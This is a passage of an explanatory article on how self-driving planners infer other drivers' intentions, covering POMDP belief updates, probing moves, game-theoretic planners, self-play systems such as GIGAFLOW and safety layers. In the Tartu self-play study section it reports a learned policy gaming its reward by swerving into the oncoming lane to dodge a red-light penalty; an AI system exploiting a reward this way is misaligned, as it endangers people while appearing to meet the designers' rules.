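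Planners that remember their own earlier plans have a related difficulty. In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found an average collision rate of 0.66% when their planner used its previous plan, 0.83% with the previous two and 0.87% with four. They suggest that old plans become misleading when the car brakes or sets off again. The memory held only the planner's own predictions, so the result doesn't show whether a longer record of *other* cars' movements would help. Filtering can make such a memory more useful. *MomADv2* (2026) added a filter to an existing planner and raised its success rate from 18.1% to 24.2% in a simulator with reacting traffic.

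Reinforcement learning discourages a policy from copying its previous actions, because a car that never sets off receives little reward and the policy trains on histories from its own driving. Zhou and colleagues combined an imitation-trained network with reinforcement learning and found the result safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) applies part of this idea to a model that writes short notes as it drives. During training, the model reads its own notes while the car follows a recorded route, so it learns to cope with errors in its notes but not with the positions its own driving mistakes would lead to.

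## Can the car infer what other drivers intend?

A recurrent network has to learn which parts of a driver's past behaviour matter. Engineers can instead specify in advance what the car should infer from that behaviour, such as whether the driver is willing to yield, and have the car calculate the probability of each possibility. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

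### From observations to a belief

A POMDP has the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP. It adds a set of observations and the probability Z(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′) of observing *o* when action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. The state can include things that no sensor measures, such as whether the driver in the next lane will yield.

Because the car can't see the whole state, it keeps a belief *b*, which gives each possible state a probability. After every action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

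*b*′(*s*′) ∝ Σ Z(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

The car sums over the states it might have been in before, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts with a belief of 0.5 that the other driver will yield. A driver who is going to yield brakes slightly with probability 0.6, and one who isn't does so with probability 0.1. If the ego vehicle sees slight braking, the belief becomes

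(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

A second such observation raises it to 0.97. If the driver had not braked the first time, it would have fallen to 0.31.

Each time the other driver brakes, the odds are multiplied by six, from 1:1 to 6:1 and then 36:1. This is valid only if each observation is a separate piece of evidence. If the car takes ten readings during a one-second touch of the brake pedal and counts each as a new observation, it will put the odds at 60 million to one.

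If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the history that helps predict what happens next. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property even when positions and speeds don't, and the equation for Q holds again with *b* in place of *s*. The car now forms different beliefs about Monday's driver, who had been easing off, and Tuesday's, who had been closing gaps, and so it acts differently.

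### Acting on a belief, and paying for a better one

Let a completed merge score +1 and waiting for a later gap score 0, as before, but suppose that moving over in front of a driver who doesn't yield forces hard braking and scores −9. If *b* is now simply the probability that the driver yields,

Q(*b*, move) = *b* − 9(1 − *b*) = 10*b* − 9

This is −4 at a belief of 0.5, −0.4 at 0.86 and +0.7 at 0.97. The car should move over only when the belief is above 0.9, which takes two brakings.

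A single observation is therefore worth nothing to a car that must decide straight afterwards, because the car will wait whatever it sees. With two observations, the car moves over if the driver brakes both times and otherwise waits, so the observations are worth 0.5 × 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 9 = 0.135.

A small probing move can do better. Suppose the ego vehicle edges towards the lane marking, which reduces the comfort score by 0.05 but makes the other driver's reaction more informative. Drivers who will yield now brake with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.02. Braking raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.98, so one observation is enough. The expected score is 0.45 − 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.31. At a belief of 0.99, the same probe isn't worthwhile, because the belief stays just above 0.9 even if the driver doesn't brake.

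Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a planner that makes such moves deliberately, for example by nudging into a human driver's lane to test their driving style. It rewards the car for reducing the entropy H of its belief, a measure of uncertainty:

reward = H(*b* before) − H(*b* after) + λ × (reward for the driving task)

In the merge example, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.59 after the first braking and 0.18 after the second. Unlike a full POMDP solution, this formula rewards information that will never change a decision, so the choice of the weight λ matters a great deal. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later journal article on the same approach, reports that active probing estimates a driver's style better than passive watching. Marco Pavone, a roboticist at Stanford, and co-authors call the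 scheme promising but object that it ignores safety constraints when it chooses a probe. This is a serious gap because the most informative probes are the ones that leave the other driver the least room to ignore them.

### Three lane changes in a thousand metres

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) tested how much inference about other drivers helps a car on a simulated four-lane freeway. The ego vehicle has 1,000 metres to get from the rightmost lane to the leftmost, among up to ten vehicles. The task resembles the one in their 2017 study with Ho, but the 2020 study defines success more strictly, uses a more capable planner and includes tests with wrong models of the drivers.

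Each simulated driver accelerates according to the Intelligent Driver Model and changes lane according to MOBIL, a rule under which a driver changes lane if their own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor times the neighbours' gain, exceeds a threshold. Eight parameters describe each driver. A timid driver has a desired speed of 27.8 metres per second and a desired gap of 2 seconds, and gives the neighbours' gain full weight. An aggressive driver has a desired speed of 38.9 metres per second and a desired gap of 1 second, and gives the neighbours' gain no weight. The ego vehicle receives the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles but none of the drivers' parameters.

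The car estimates other drivers' intentions with a particle filter, which represents the belief about each driver as a set of up to 5,000 guesses, or particles. At every step, the filter uses each guess to predict what the driver will do. It gives more weight to guesses whose predictions match the driver's observed speed and lane, and draws its next set mostly from those.

The planner, POMCPOW, then simulates many possible futures from the current belief and arranges them in a tree of actions and observations. It most often simulates the actions that look best so far. Speeds vary continuously, so two simulated futures hardly ever produce the same observation. In a simpler tree search, each branch therefore holds a single particle, and the search proceeds as if the next observation would reveal everything about the other drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2018) prove in *Online Algorithms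 for POMDPs with Continuous State, Action, and Observation Spaces* that this leads to a suboptimal policy however long the search runs. POMCPOW avoids this problem by keeping a weighted set of particles in each branch.

The comparison planners all used the same basic search, so the differences come from what each one assumes about other drivers.

| Planner | Assumption about other drivers | Outcome |
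|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour (MDP) | All have the same average traits | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe situations |
| Naive MDP | Traits are redrawn at random at every step | Safe, but never succeeded more than 80% of the time |
| Mean state | Each has the average traits in the current belief | Usually better than both MDPs, but overconfident |
| QMDP | Traits are uncertain now and known after one step | Better than mean state unless traits were closely linked |
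| POMCPOW | Traits stay uncertain, and later observations refine the belief | Matched or beat QMDP |

Compared with the two MDP baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. The naive MDP is especially relevant to the Markov assumption because it is what engineers would get by fitting a Markov model of positions and speeds to pooled data from all drivers. In such a model, a driver who has just been patient is as likely as any other to be aggressive a moment later, so the planner can't learn about individual drivers by observing them and has to be cautious with everyone.

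QMDP's assumption that uncertainty disappears after one step greatly reduces computation, but it removes any reason to probe. It can also make a car wait too long. In the merge example, at a belief of 0.97, QMDP values another moment of watching at 0.97 because it assumes the car will learn the driver's intention without having to probe and then act perfectly. Moving over now is worth only 0.73, so unless watching carries a penalty, the car keeps watching until the gap closes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some conditions because the freeway task did not require probing that carried a penalty.

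The results depended mainly on how closely a driver's traits were linked. When all eight parameters varied independently, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, QMDP clearly beat the mean-state planner, and all three fell well short of a planner that knew every driver's parameters. When a single "aggressiveness" value determined all eight, the simple mean-state planner nearly matched the planner that knew them. A car can easily observe how fast someone drives, and in such traffic it can infer from this how polite they are. Traffic data would be needed to determine whether real drivers' traits are linked this closely.

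An episode counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or drops below 15 metres per second. None of these figures is a crash rate, because crashes can't happen when the simulated drivers always stop in time and the planners discard any action that would lead to a crash.

For two of the planners with poor models of other drivers, one increase in the safety penalty seems to have backfired, raising the share of unsafe episodes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the planner becoming more cautious and so taking longer to cross, which exposed it to more events that its model did not predict. Hard braking *per kilometre* did fall.

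### When the model of other drivers is wrong

In the main experiment, the planner knew exactly how traits were distributed among the drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested it with the wrong degree of correlation between traits, and its performance declined only gradually. They then multiplied the true range of traits by factors from 0.2 to 2 while the planner kept assuming the original range. The planner did significantly worse when the drivers were more extreme than it assumed, but only slightly worse when they were less extreme. The researchers conclude that developers should assume a wider range of drivers than they expect the car to meet.

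This is useful advice, but the tests varied only the driver model's parameters. The simulated drivers still followed the same two formulas that the planner used to predict them, with no delayed reactions and no memory of what the ego vehicle did earlier. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their study, because its formulas come from research on large-scale traffic flow and leave out intentions that change while driving. The experiment therefore estimates how much inference can help if engineers have roughly the right kind of model. That condition can fail on the road, as illustrated by Waymo's school-bus recall, which followed a change in how its cars predict intentions.

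The car's belief about a driver's intention has to account for the intention changing. Ulbrich and Maurer, who work on lane-change decisions, point out that a driver may leave a large gap open for several seconds and then suddenly accelerate. A POMDP can allow for this through its transition probabilities. In the merge example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the driver switches between yielding and not yielding before the ego vehicle moves. The belief of 0.97 then falls to 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 ≈ 0.88, below the threshold of 0.9, so the car should wait. Without the possibility of a switch, the belief would stay at 0.97 and the car would merge.

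### Planning quickly enough to drive

Solving even finite-horizon POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient exact method that works for all of them is unlikely to exist. The freeway problem has eight hidden parameters for each of several drivers, which puts it far beyond exact solution. Sunberg and Kochenderfer limited the search to 1,000 iterations for each 0.75-second step, but their 2020 paper gives no running times, so we can't tell from it whether the planner is fast enough for a real car.

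*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that solves a simplified version of the problem well within the usual 100-millisecond planning cycle. It uses the QMDP assumption to split the search into independent pieces, one for each sampled future, which an ordinary processor can work through in parallel. On nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded city scenes for 15 seconds at a time, the planner reached its best scores with 14 milliseconds of planning per decision. Two other POMDP planners, Hi-Drive and HyP-DESPOT, took 503 and 259 milliseconds on the same hardware. Vec-QMDP needed 65 milliseconds in total, including the time to predict other road users.

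It also drops the hand-written driver formulas. A neural network predicts several possible trajectories for each road user from the scene, with a probability for each. The planner draws 64 combinations of these trajectories and compares nine manoeuvres in each combination. The manoeuvres combine three paths, such as keeping or changing lane, with three positions, in the centre or a metre to either side. The planner then works out detailed trajectories, oversampling futures in which nearby road users do something dangerous and correcting for this by importance sampling.

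On the hardest scenes, with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, Vec-QMDP scored 84.2 out of 100, compared with 83.1 for Hi-Drive and 68.8 for a purely learned planner. Vec-QMDP's much faster search therefore added only about one point over Hi-Drive, and the scores stopped improving after 14 milliseconds. Better predictions would probably now help more than further computation.

In those predictions, each road user in a sampled future keeps to its predicted trajectory whatever the ego vehicle does. The planner can therefore recognise that a driver will probably yield, but not that the driver would yield *if* the ego vehicle edged over. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the QMDP assumption can't fully capture active information gathering. Adding a reward for lower entropy partly compensated for this in RockSample, a standard POMDP puzzle unrelated to traffic.

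One remedy is to train the network to predict what other drivers will do if the ego vehicle follows a particular plan. Recordings are risky training data for this. If the recorded drivers mostly changed lanes in front of people who were already slowing down, the network will learn that people nearly always yield to a car that changes lanes. It may then recommend changing lanes in front of someone who does not intend to yield.

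Contingency planning makes the car less dependent on an immediate correct prediction. An ordinary planner commits to one trajectory, which must either suit the most probable future or be cautious enough for all of them. A contingency plan has a shared beginning and then a separate branch for each possible intention. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 metres per second, 100 metres before its lane ends. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 43 metres to stop. It can therefore drive on for 57 metres, or about three and a half seconds, and still be able to merge or stop. By then it will have observed much more of the other driver's behaviour.

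Such a plan is a small POMDP policy with a hand-designed structure, in which a few branches split at a fixed time. Its safety depends on the fallback branch. Some planners require the fallback to work in every predicted future, while others require it to work only with a high enough probability. Neither requirement protects against a future that was not predicted.

### When other drivers respond to the plan

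The game-theoretic alternative treats other drivers as people with aims of their own, who respond to what the ego vehicle does. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that a car that merely predicts others and keeps out of their way becomes defensive and hard for people to read. Their planner chooses its own actions *u*_R to maximise

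R_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H\*(*x*, *u*_R))

where *x* is the current state, R_R is the reward of the automated car and *u*_H\* is the human driver's best response to its plan. This response maximises the human's own reward, R_H, which the researchers learn from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game for two players, with the automated car as the leader.

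The resulting behaviour looks social, although nobody programmed any signals. The car merges in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocks two lanes to get them to use a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection so that they go first. In a user study, people tended to respond as planned. This supports the idea that a car can influence drivers by planning for their responses, but such a study can't show how rarely drivers respond differently.

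This approach can make a car drive too aggressively. Suppose the other driver loses 1 point of reward for braking and 10 for a collision. Whenever the ego vehicle pulls across, the driver's best response is to brake, so the planner always pulls across. Sadigh and colleagues also use a softer model, in which the probability of each response is proportional to exp(R_H). The driver then fails to brake with probability 1/(1 + e⁹), or about 1 in 8,000. But a driver who is looking at a phone isn't comparing these rewards, so the formula can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The best-response model also assumes that the human responds to the car's whole plan, whereas a real driver has to guess the plan from the car's first movements.

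Drivers also differ in how much they care about others. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses this as an angle φ:

value to the driver = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

A selfish driver has φ = 0°, and one who weighs both rewards equally has φ = 45°. If yielding loses the driver 1 point and gains the ego vehicle 2, the driver yields when φ is above about 27°. The car can treat φ as the hidden state of a POMDP, update its belief about φ from the driver's behaviour, and use the game to predict what happens next. This combines the two approaches but requires solving a game for each candidate angle. Planners can reduce the computation with a hierarchy of two games, a coarse one over many seconds and a detailed one over the next moment. They use the coarse game's values to score the final states of the detailed game.

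Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a similar idea on a narrow street where two oncoming cars can't pass at once. Each car had a fixed level of cooperativeness, unknown to the other. The least cooperative car optimized only for its own speed, and the most cooperative gave no preference to either car going first. Christoph Killing, who led the work, told Tech Briefs that the network receives several recent observations together and implicitly forms a belief about the other car from them. At the best setting of its own cooperativeness, the policy got both cars through more than 99% of the time. It had the most trouble when both cars were very uncooperative or both were very cooperative. The tests were simulated and involved only automated cars, and Killing named tests with human drivers as a next step.

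### The doubts of 2016

The narrow street also shows why choosing a game is difficult. Two outcomes are stable: the first car goes and the second waits, or the reverse. In either case, neither driver gains by changing only their own choice, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome they will settle on. If each expects the other to wait, they collide, and if each expects the other to go, both are stuck.

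Besides POMDPs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered stochastic games, which extend MDPs to several players, as a more direct way to deal with other road users. The learning methods they mentioned included minimax-Q, which assumes that the other player is trying to make the learner lose, and Nash-Q, which assumes that everyone plays a stable outcome like those on the narrow street. Minimax-Q is a poor fit for a merge, because a driver who wanted a collision could nearly always cause one, and a car that planned for this would hardly move. With Nash-Q, the car still has to work out which stable outcome the other driver has in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubted both frameworks partly because learning among several agents is inherently more complex than learning alone.

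Their worry about impractical algorithms concerned reinforcement learning, where the policy has to learn its skill in advance. Planners that search while the car is driving avoid much of that difficulty, and the best are now fast enough to do so. The unpredictability of other road users is harder to deal with, and it brings back the problem of rare events. If one driver in a million would react to a merge by accelerating into the gap, a sample of 64 futures has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including that reaction. Importance sampling can make the planner consider such a reaction more often, but only if the prediction model includes it. Mobileye's later safety rules therefore replace the prediction with a limit on how badly other drivers can reasonably be expected to behave.

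## Can self-play replace a model of other drivers?

A car that infers intentions needs a model of how drivers with each intention behave, which somebody has to write or fit to data. Self-play seems to make this model unnecessary. Developers put many cars in a simulator, let copies of the learning policy drive them, and reward each car for its own trip. The surrounding traffic then improves as the policy does.

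The idea comes from two-player games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the best strategy guarantees a certain minimum result against any opponent, so a program that finds it by playing itself doesn't need to know whom it will face. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes are in variants of such games, and that driving probably isn't one. Two drivers in a merge both lose from a crash and both gain from agreeing on who goes first, so how well a strategy works depends on what the other driver expects.

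### Taking turns to learn

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used self-play in their 2016 double-merge demonstration, in a simulator they initialised by imitation learning. They divided the simulated drivers into two groups, A and B. Group A drove with fixed parameters while group B learned by policy gradient. When B's training converged, they froze B and trained A against it, and they kept swapping roles for ten rounds.

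The freezing keeps the policy-gradient formula valid. Write θ_A and θ_B for the parameters of the two groups. While B learns, the probability of the next state is

P(*s*′ | *h*, *a*; θ_A)

This expression includes θ_A because the reference drivers help determine what happens next. But θ_A is constant for the whole round, so the expression's gradient with respect to θ_B is zero and the formula holds however group A drives. Strictly, the argument requires that each scene contain only one learner, since any other learner would also use θ_B. The 2016 paper refers to videos of the result but reports no success or crash rates.

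Later systems often skip the freezing and let the current policy drive every car. Each update then improves a car's response to the others' current behaviour, but the same update also changes that behaviour. This works well in practice, but the policy is no longer optimizing a fixed objective, and the final policy can depend on the initial one.

### What GIGAFLOW assumes about drivers

The largest published example is GIGAFLOW, a self-play simulator that a team at Apple built and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The worlds use 128 distorted versions of eight synthetic maps, and each car starts at a random place and has to reach random destinations. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving,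 in under ten days. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

Cars earn reward for reaching their goals and making progress. They lose it for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, harsh acceleration, reversing and driving badly in their lane. Most of the weights on these terms vary at random from car to car, so a few cars will drive against the traffic. The basic collision penalty, for example, ranges from 0 to 3, so some cars lose little or no reward for crashing. Each car receives its own weights as an input but can't observe those of other cars. Training also makes up to 5% of cars occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

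GIGAFLOW therefore contains a model of other drivers. The researchers specified what drivers want and which mistakes they make, and training produced the behaviour. This is much less work than specifying the behaviour directly, but the result still depends on whether real drivers' goals and mistakes fall within the range the researchers chose.

The policy is a feed-forward network with about three million parameters, plus a critic of the same size. It takes the present positions and speeds of nearby road users as input and has no memory. It can't recognise that the driver alongside has already closed two gaps, so it has to choose an action that works reasonably well across all the drivers who might be in that position. The same network controls the other drivers, so they have no memory either. The training traffic includes drivers with hidden temperaments, but none of them reacts to hesitation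 that the ego vehicle showed three seconds earlier.

Most of this driving is uneventful, so the learner discards about 80% of steps, those on which the chosen action was neither noticeably better nor worse than expected. This more than doubled the speed of training. In shorter comparison runs, a policy trained without this filter failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

### Benchmarks, and 17.5 years between incidents

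Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat the best earlier result on each. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On one set of long CARLA routes, it scored 92, against 83 for a hand-written expert that also received exact positions. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, against 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation. The researchers reviewed all 187 of its Waymax collisions and judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five.

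The paper misleadingly describes some of these tests as driving among human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control the other cars from recorded starting positions, and in CARLA the traffic follows hand-written rules. The scores are good evidence that the policy can cope with kinds of drivers it did not train with, but it has not driven among people.

The best-known result comes from a longer test, in which the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 153,000 hours and more than 3 million kilometres. An incident was any collision or departure from the road, however slight. By comparison, American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, according to figures quoted in the paper.

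But the same policy drove all 50 cars in each world, with every car set to the same cautious style. The test also left out noise in the vehicles' dynamics, used regular traffic lights, and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side to the policy. It therefore shows how rarely careful copies of one driver collide with each other, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or in a hurry.

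The simulated rate of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour is also far above the target Mobileye proposed in 2017, one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours. It would meet that target only if fewer than one incident in 6,500 were fatal. The simulation doesn't show whether this is the case, because it detects collisions without modelling their consequences.

### Copies can agree on the wrong convention

An invented example shows why success among copies may not carry over to people. Two cars approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road. They can follow the rule "main road first" or the rule "side road first". If both follow the same rule, each scores 1. Otherwise both wait or both go, and each scores 0. Let θ be the probability that a copy follows "main road first". A driver who follows that rule scores θ on average, and one who follows the other scores 1 − θ, so the advantage of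 "main road first" is

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

This is positive when θ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever rule is more common at the start. A policy that begins at 0.51 learns the human rule, and one that begins at 0.49 learns the opposite. Both end with a perfect score in self-play, but the second scores 0 among people.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe trying to build a system like GIGAFLOW for the Estonian city of Tartu. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars and never crashed, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene. Training had attached no penalty to the lines, so it did not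 teach the policy what they mean to people.

Running a red light carried a penalty, but the stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and passing the red light there. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. They also found that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. When it overtook into the path of an oncoming car in CARLA, both cars sometimes braked and then stayed where they were.

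These policies were much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. They had about a tenth of the parameters, and the main one trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. On one set of CARLA routes it scored 29, against 93 for GIGAFLOW, which hardly ever ran a red light or a stop sign. More training might have removed many of the errors. But if neither the reward nor the data specifies a convention, training can produce either version of it, however long it lasts.

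### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Developers can add reward terms until the policy behaves as people expect, but this is slow, and they have to notice each missing convention first. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) kept the reward very simple and instead added a small amount of human driving data. A car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

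They first trained a network to imitate human drivers from Waymo's recordings, then froze it as an "anchor". Next they trained a new policy by self-play, for 20 billion steps, with an additional penalty:

λ × D_KL(anchor ‖ policy)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ was 0.075. The penalty applies in the situations the new policy gets into, including ones the human drivers never met. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Unlike GIGAFLOW's policy, this one has a recurrent layer, so both the ego vehicle and the cars around it could respond to earlier events.

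With 30 minutes of data, the anchor is a poor driver. On its own it completed only 37% of the test scenarios. The junction example suggests why it can still be useful. Suppose the anchor follows "main road first" with probability 0.9. The total push towards that rule is then

(2θ − 1) + 0.075 × (0.9/θ − 0.1/(1 − θ))

At θ = 0.5 the reward gives no push and the anchor contributes 0.12, so the copies settle on the human rule. They now do so from any starting point above about 0.43. The anchor only has to tip the choice between rules that work equally well, so the policy doesn't have to learn to drive from it. Copies that start at 0.3 still learn the wrong rule. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the anchor improves the policy.

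The policies were tested on 10,000 unseen scenarios from Waymo's recordings. In each scenario, the policy drove one car and all other road users followed their recorded paths. SMART, in the last row, is a leading imitation model.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
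| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. However, the policy left the road more than twice as often, so the share of fully successful trips hardly changed. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the policy to recorded behaviour instead of letting self-play explore freely, and the extra departures from the road may result from a similar restriction.

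Some of the improvement probably has little to do with conventions. Without human data, the policy drove very fast, because its reward discounted later success and had no term for comfort. Its average episode lasted 3.8 seconds, versus 6.4 for the anchored policy. GIGAFLOW's reward has several terms that discourage such driving, so the experiment doesn't show how much human data would add to a carefully designed reward. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human driving, but its anchor is a large model trained on Waymo's full dataset. The newer experiment suggests that much less data may be enough.

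### Why recorded drivers are a weak test

A recorded driver can't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle stops where the car in the recording drove on, the driver behind runs into it. Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately for this reason, but that doesn't correct for replayed drivers who are too accommodating. A driver who slowed down in the recording to let the original car merge will slow down again, even if the ego vehicle has just behaved so aggressively that a real person would have closed the gap. The test therefore can't show whether people would understand the policy's movements, which is the main doubt about self-play.

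The test also favours policies that stay close to the original car, because the recorded traffic left room for that car where and when it drove. An anchored policy keeps to a more human pace, so it is more likely to be in that space. Its error along the direction of travel was 5.6 metres, compared with 13.3 metres without human data. Part of its advantage may come from fitting into the recorded traffic.

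Another of their results supports this suspicion. Policies trained directly against replayed drivers, with no self-play, had the lowest at-fault collision rates in the replay test, at 0.2% to 0.3%. When copies of those policies drove together, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A policy can therefore do very well among recorded drivers without having learned to deal with drivers who respond to it.

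The at-fault collision rate of the anchored policies rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8% on 200 especially interactive scenarios. In some of those collisions, a replayed car cut in so abruptly that the crash was almost unavoidable. Cornelisse and colleagues also used traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which does react, but only according to a fixed formula. They leave open how far these results apply to real roads.

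### From exact positions to camera images

GIGAFLOW's policy receives a list of positions and speeds, whereas an end-to-end system works from images. Self-play needs billions of steps, and running a large vision network at each one takes too much computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in three stages.

The researchers first trained a small teacher policy by self-play on exact positions, following GIGAFLOW's method. Then a camera-based student policy drove every vehicle in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws traffic as plain boxes. They copied each training scene, let the teacher drive on from there, and trained the student to predict the teacher's path. Finally, they retrained only the student's vision layers, using pairs of real photographs and box drawings of the same scene. In a test with a smaller network, learning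 from a teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning to reach the same score. *Pictura* (2026) trains a policy directly by self-play on rendered images, but does not yet overcome the difference between its drawings and real camera images.

Rowe and colleagues then compared their training methods in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings. The same network scored 18.6 after imitating fixed examples from Gigapixel, 30.1 when it drove one car and the teacher corrected it, and 33.2 when it drove all the cars. Most of the gain therefore came from training the network on its own mistakes. Self-play added 3.1 points, and some of that may come from having more training data, because every car in a scene supplied examples.

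A stronger version of the network trained by self-play scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the self-play version scored lower, at 21.6 against 32.5. It tended to yield to these cars and then get stuck, while the imitation version often got away by driving fast. When they did collide, the self-play version was moving at 1.95 metres per second on average and the imitation version at 5.27. A higher score in these scenes therefore partly reflects a more dangerous driving style.

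*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares training with and without self-play more directly. It too has a teacher trained by reinforcement learning and a student that sees only camera images. By default, the teacher drives only the ego vehicle, and most surrounding cars follow an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model. In the self-play version, the teacher also controls some of the other cars. Xiaomi's team found that self-play made little difference on nuPlan.

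The team attributes the nuPlan result to the benchmark's traffic, which follows the Intelligent Driver Model. A policy trained in such traffic has already practised against the drivers it meets in the test, so it has little to gain from training with others. The team still uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads, because it expects policy-controlled cars to respond more naturally. Both choices are reasonable, but the belief that self-play helps around people rests on that expectation, and a benchmark with formula-driven traffic can't test that belief.

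### Mobileye's Artificial Community Intelligence

Mobileye now has its own self-play system, called Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI). According to Mobileye, ACI trains the driving policy on simulated sensing states (the positions of objects and lanes) instead of photorealistic images. It places cars, pedestrians, buses and other road users on detailed maps from the company's mapping system. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Shashua presented it as an idea from academic research that nobody had previously implemented at commercial scale. The article also reports that ACI trains for billions of simulated hours overnight.

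That figure is plausible. GIGAFLOW's eight processors simulate 42 years of driving in an hour, or about 4.4 million hours in a twelve-hour night. Simulating a billion hours in one such night would take roughly 230 eight-processor machines, which a large company can afford. But neither the number of simulated hours, which measures computing power, nor the description of the system measures how well the policy drives among people.

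On paper, one night of such simulation would exceed the 10⁹ hours of driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered infeasible in 2017. But it would measure the crash rate only among simulated drivers, and they argued in the same paper that showing that a simulator matches reality is as hard as validating the policy itself. Mobileye doesn't rely on ACI alone for safety. It says that a fast system, which includes a separate safety layer, makes the reflexive decisions, while a slower system handles decisions that require reasoning about the whole scene and don't affect safety.

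## Can safety be enforced outside the learned part?

In the design that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016, a network learns how to negotiate with other drivers, while a conventional planner that doesn't learn prevents crashes. The whole policy is a chain of two functions:

trajectory = π_T(π_D(*s*))

The learned function π_D maps the state *s* to a set of "desires", such as a target speed. The fixed function π_T turns these desires into a short trajectory and rejects any trajectory that breaks a hard constraint, regardless of its reward. The reward therefore doesn't need a very large penalty for crashes, which would add variance to learning.

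### From desires to a trajectory

In the double merge, the network chooses a target speed and a lateral position for its own car, and a label for each of the other cars. The lateral position is the centre of one of four lanes or the line between two of them. The labels are "give way", "take way" (go first) and "offset" (keep clear).

The planner compares trajectories of ten points, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, so it plans one second ahead. Each trajectory gets penalties for missing the target speed, for missing the target lateral position and for each label it goes against. The planner minimises the weighted sum of these penalties.

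To calculate the cost of a "give way" label, the planner uses a prediction of the other car's path. Let *i* be the first step at which the ego vehicle comes close to that path, and *j* the step at which the other car reaches the same place. The ego vehicle should arrive at least half a second later, so the cost is

max(0, 0.1 × (*j* − *i*) + 0.5)

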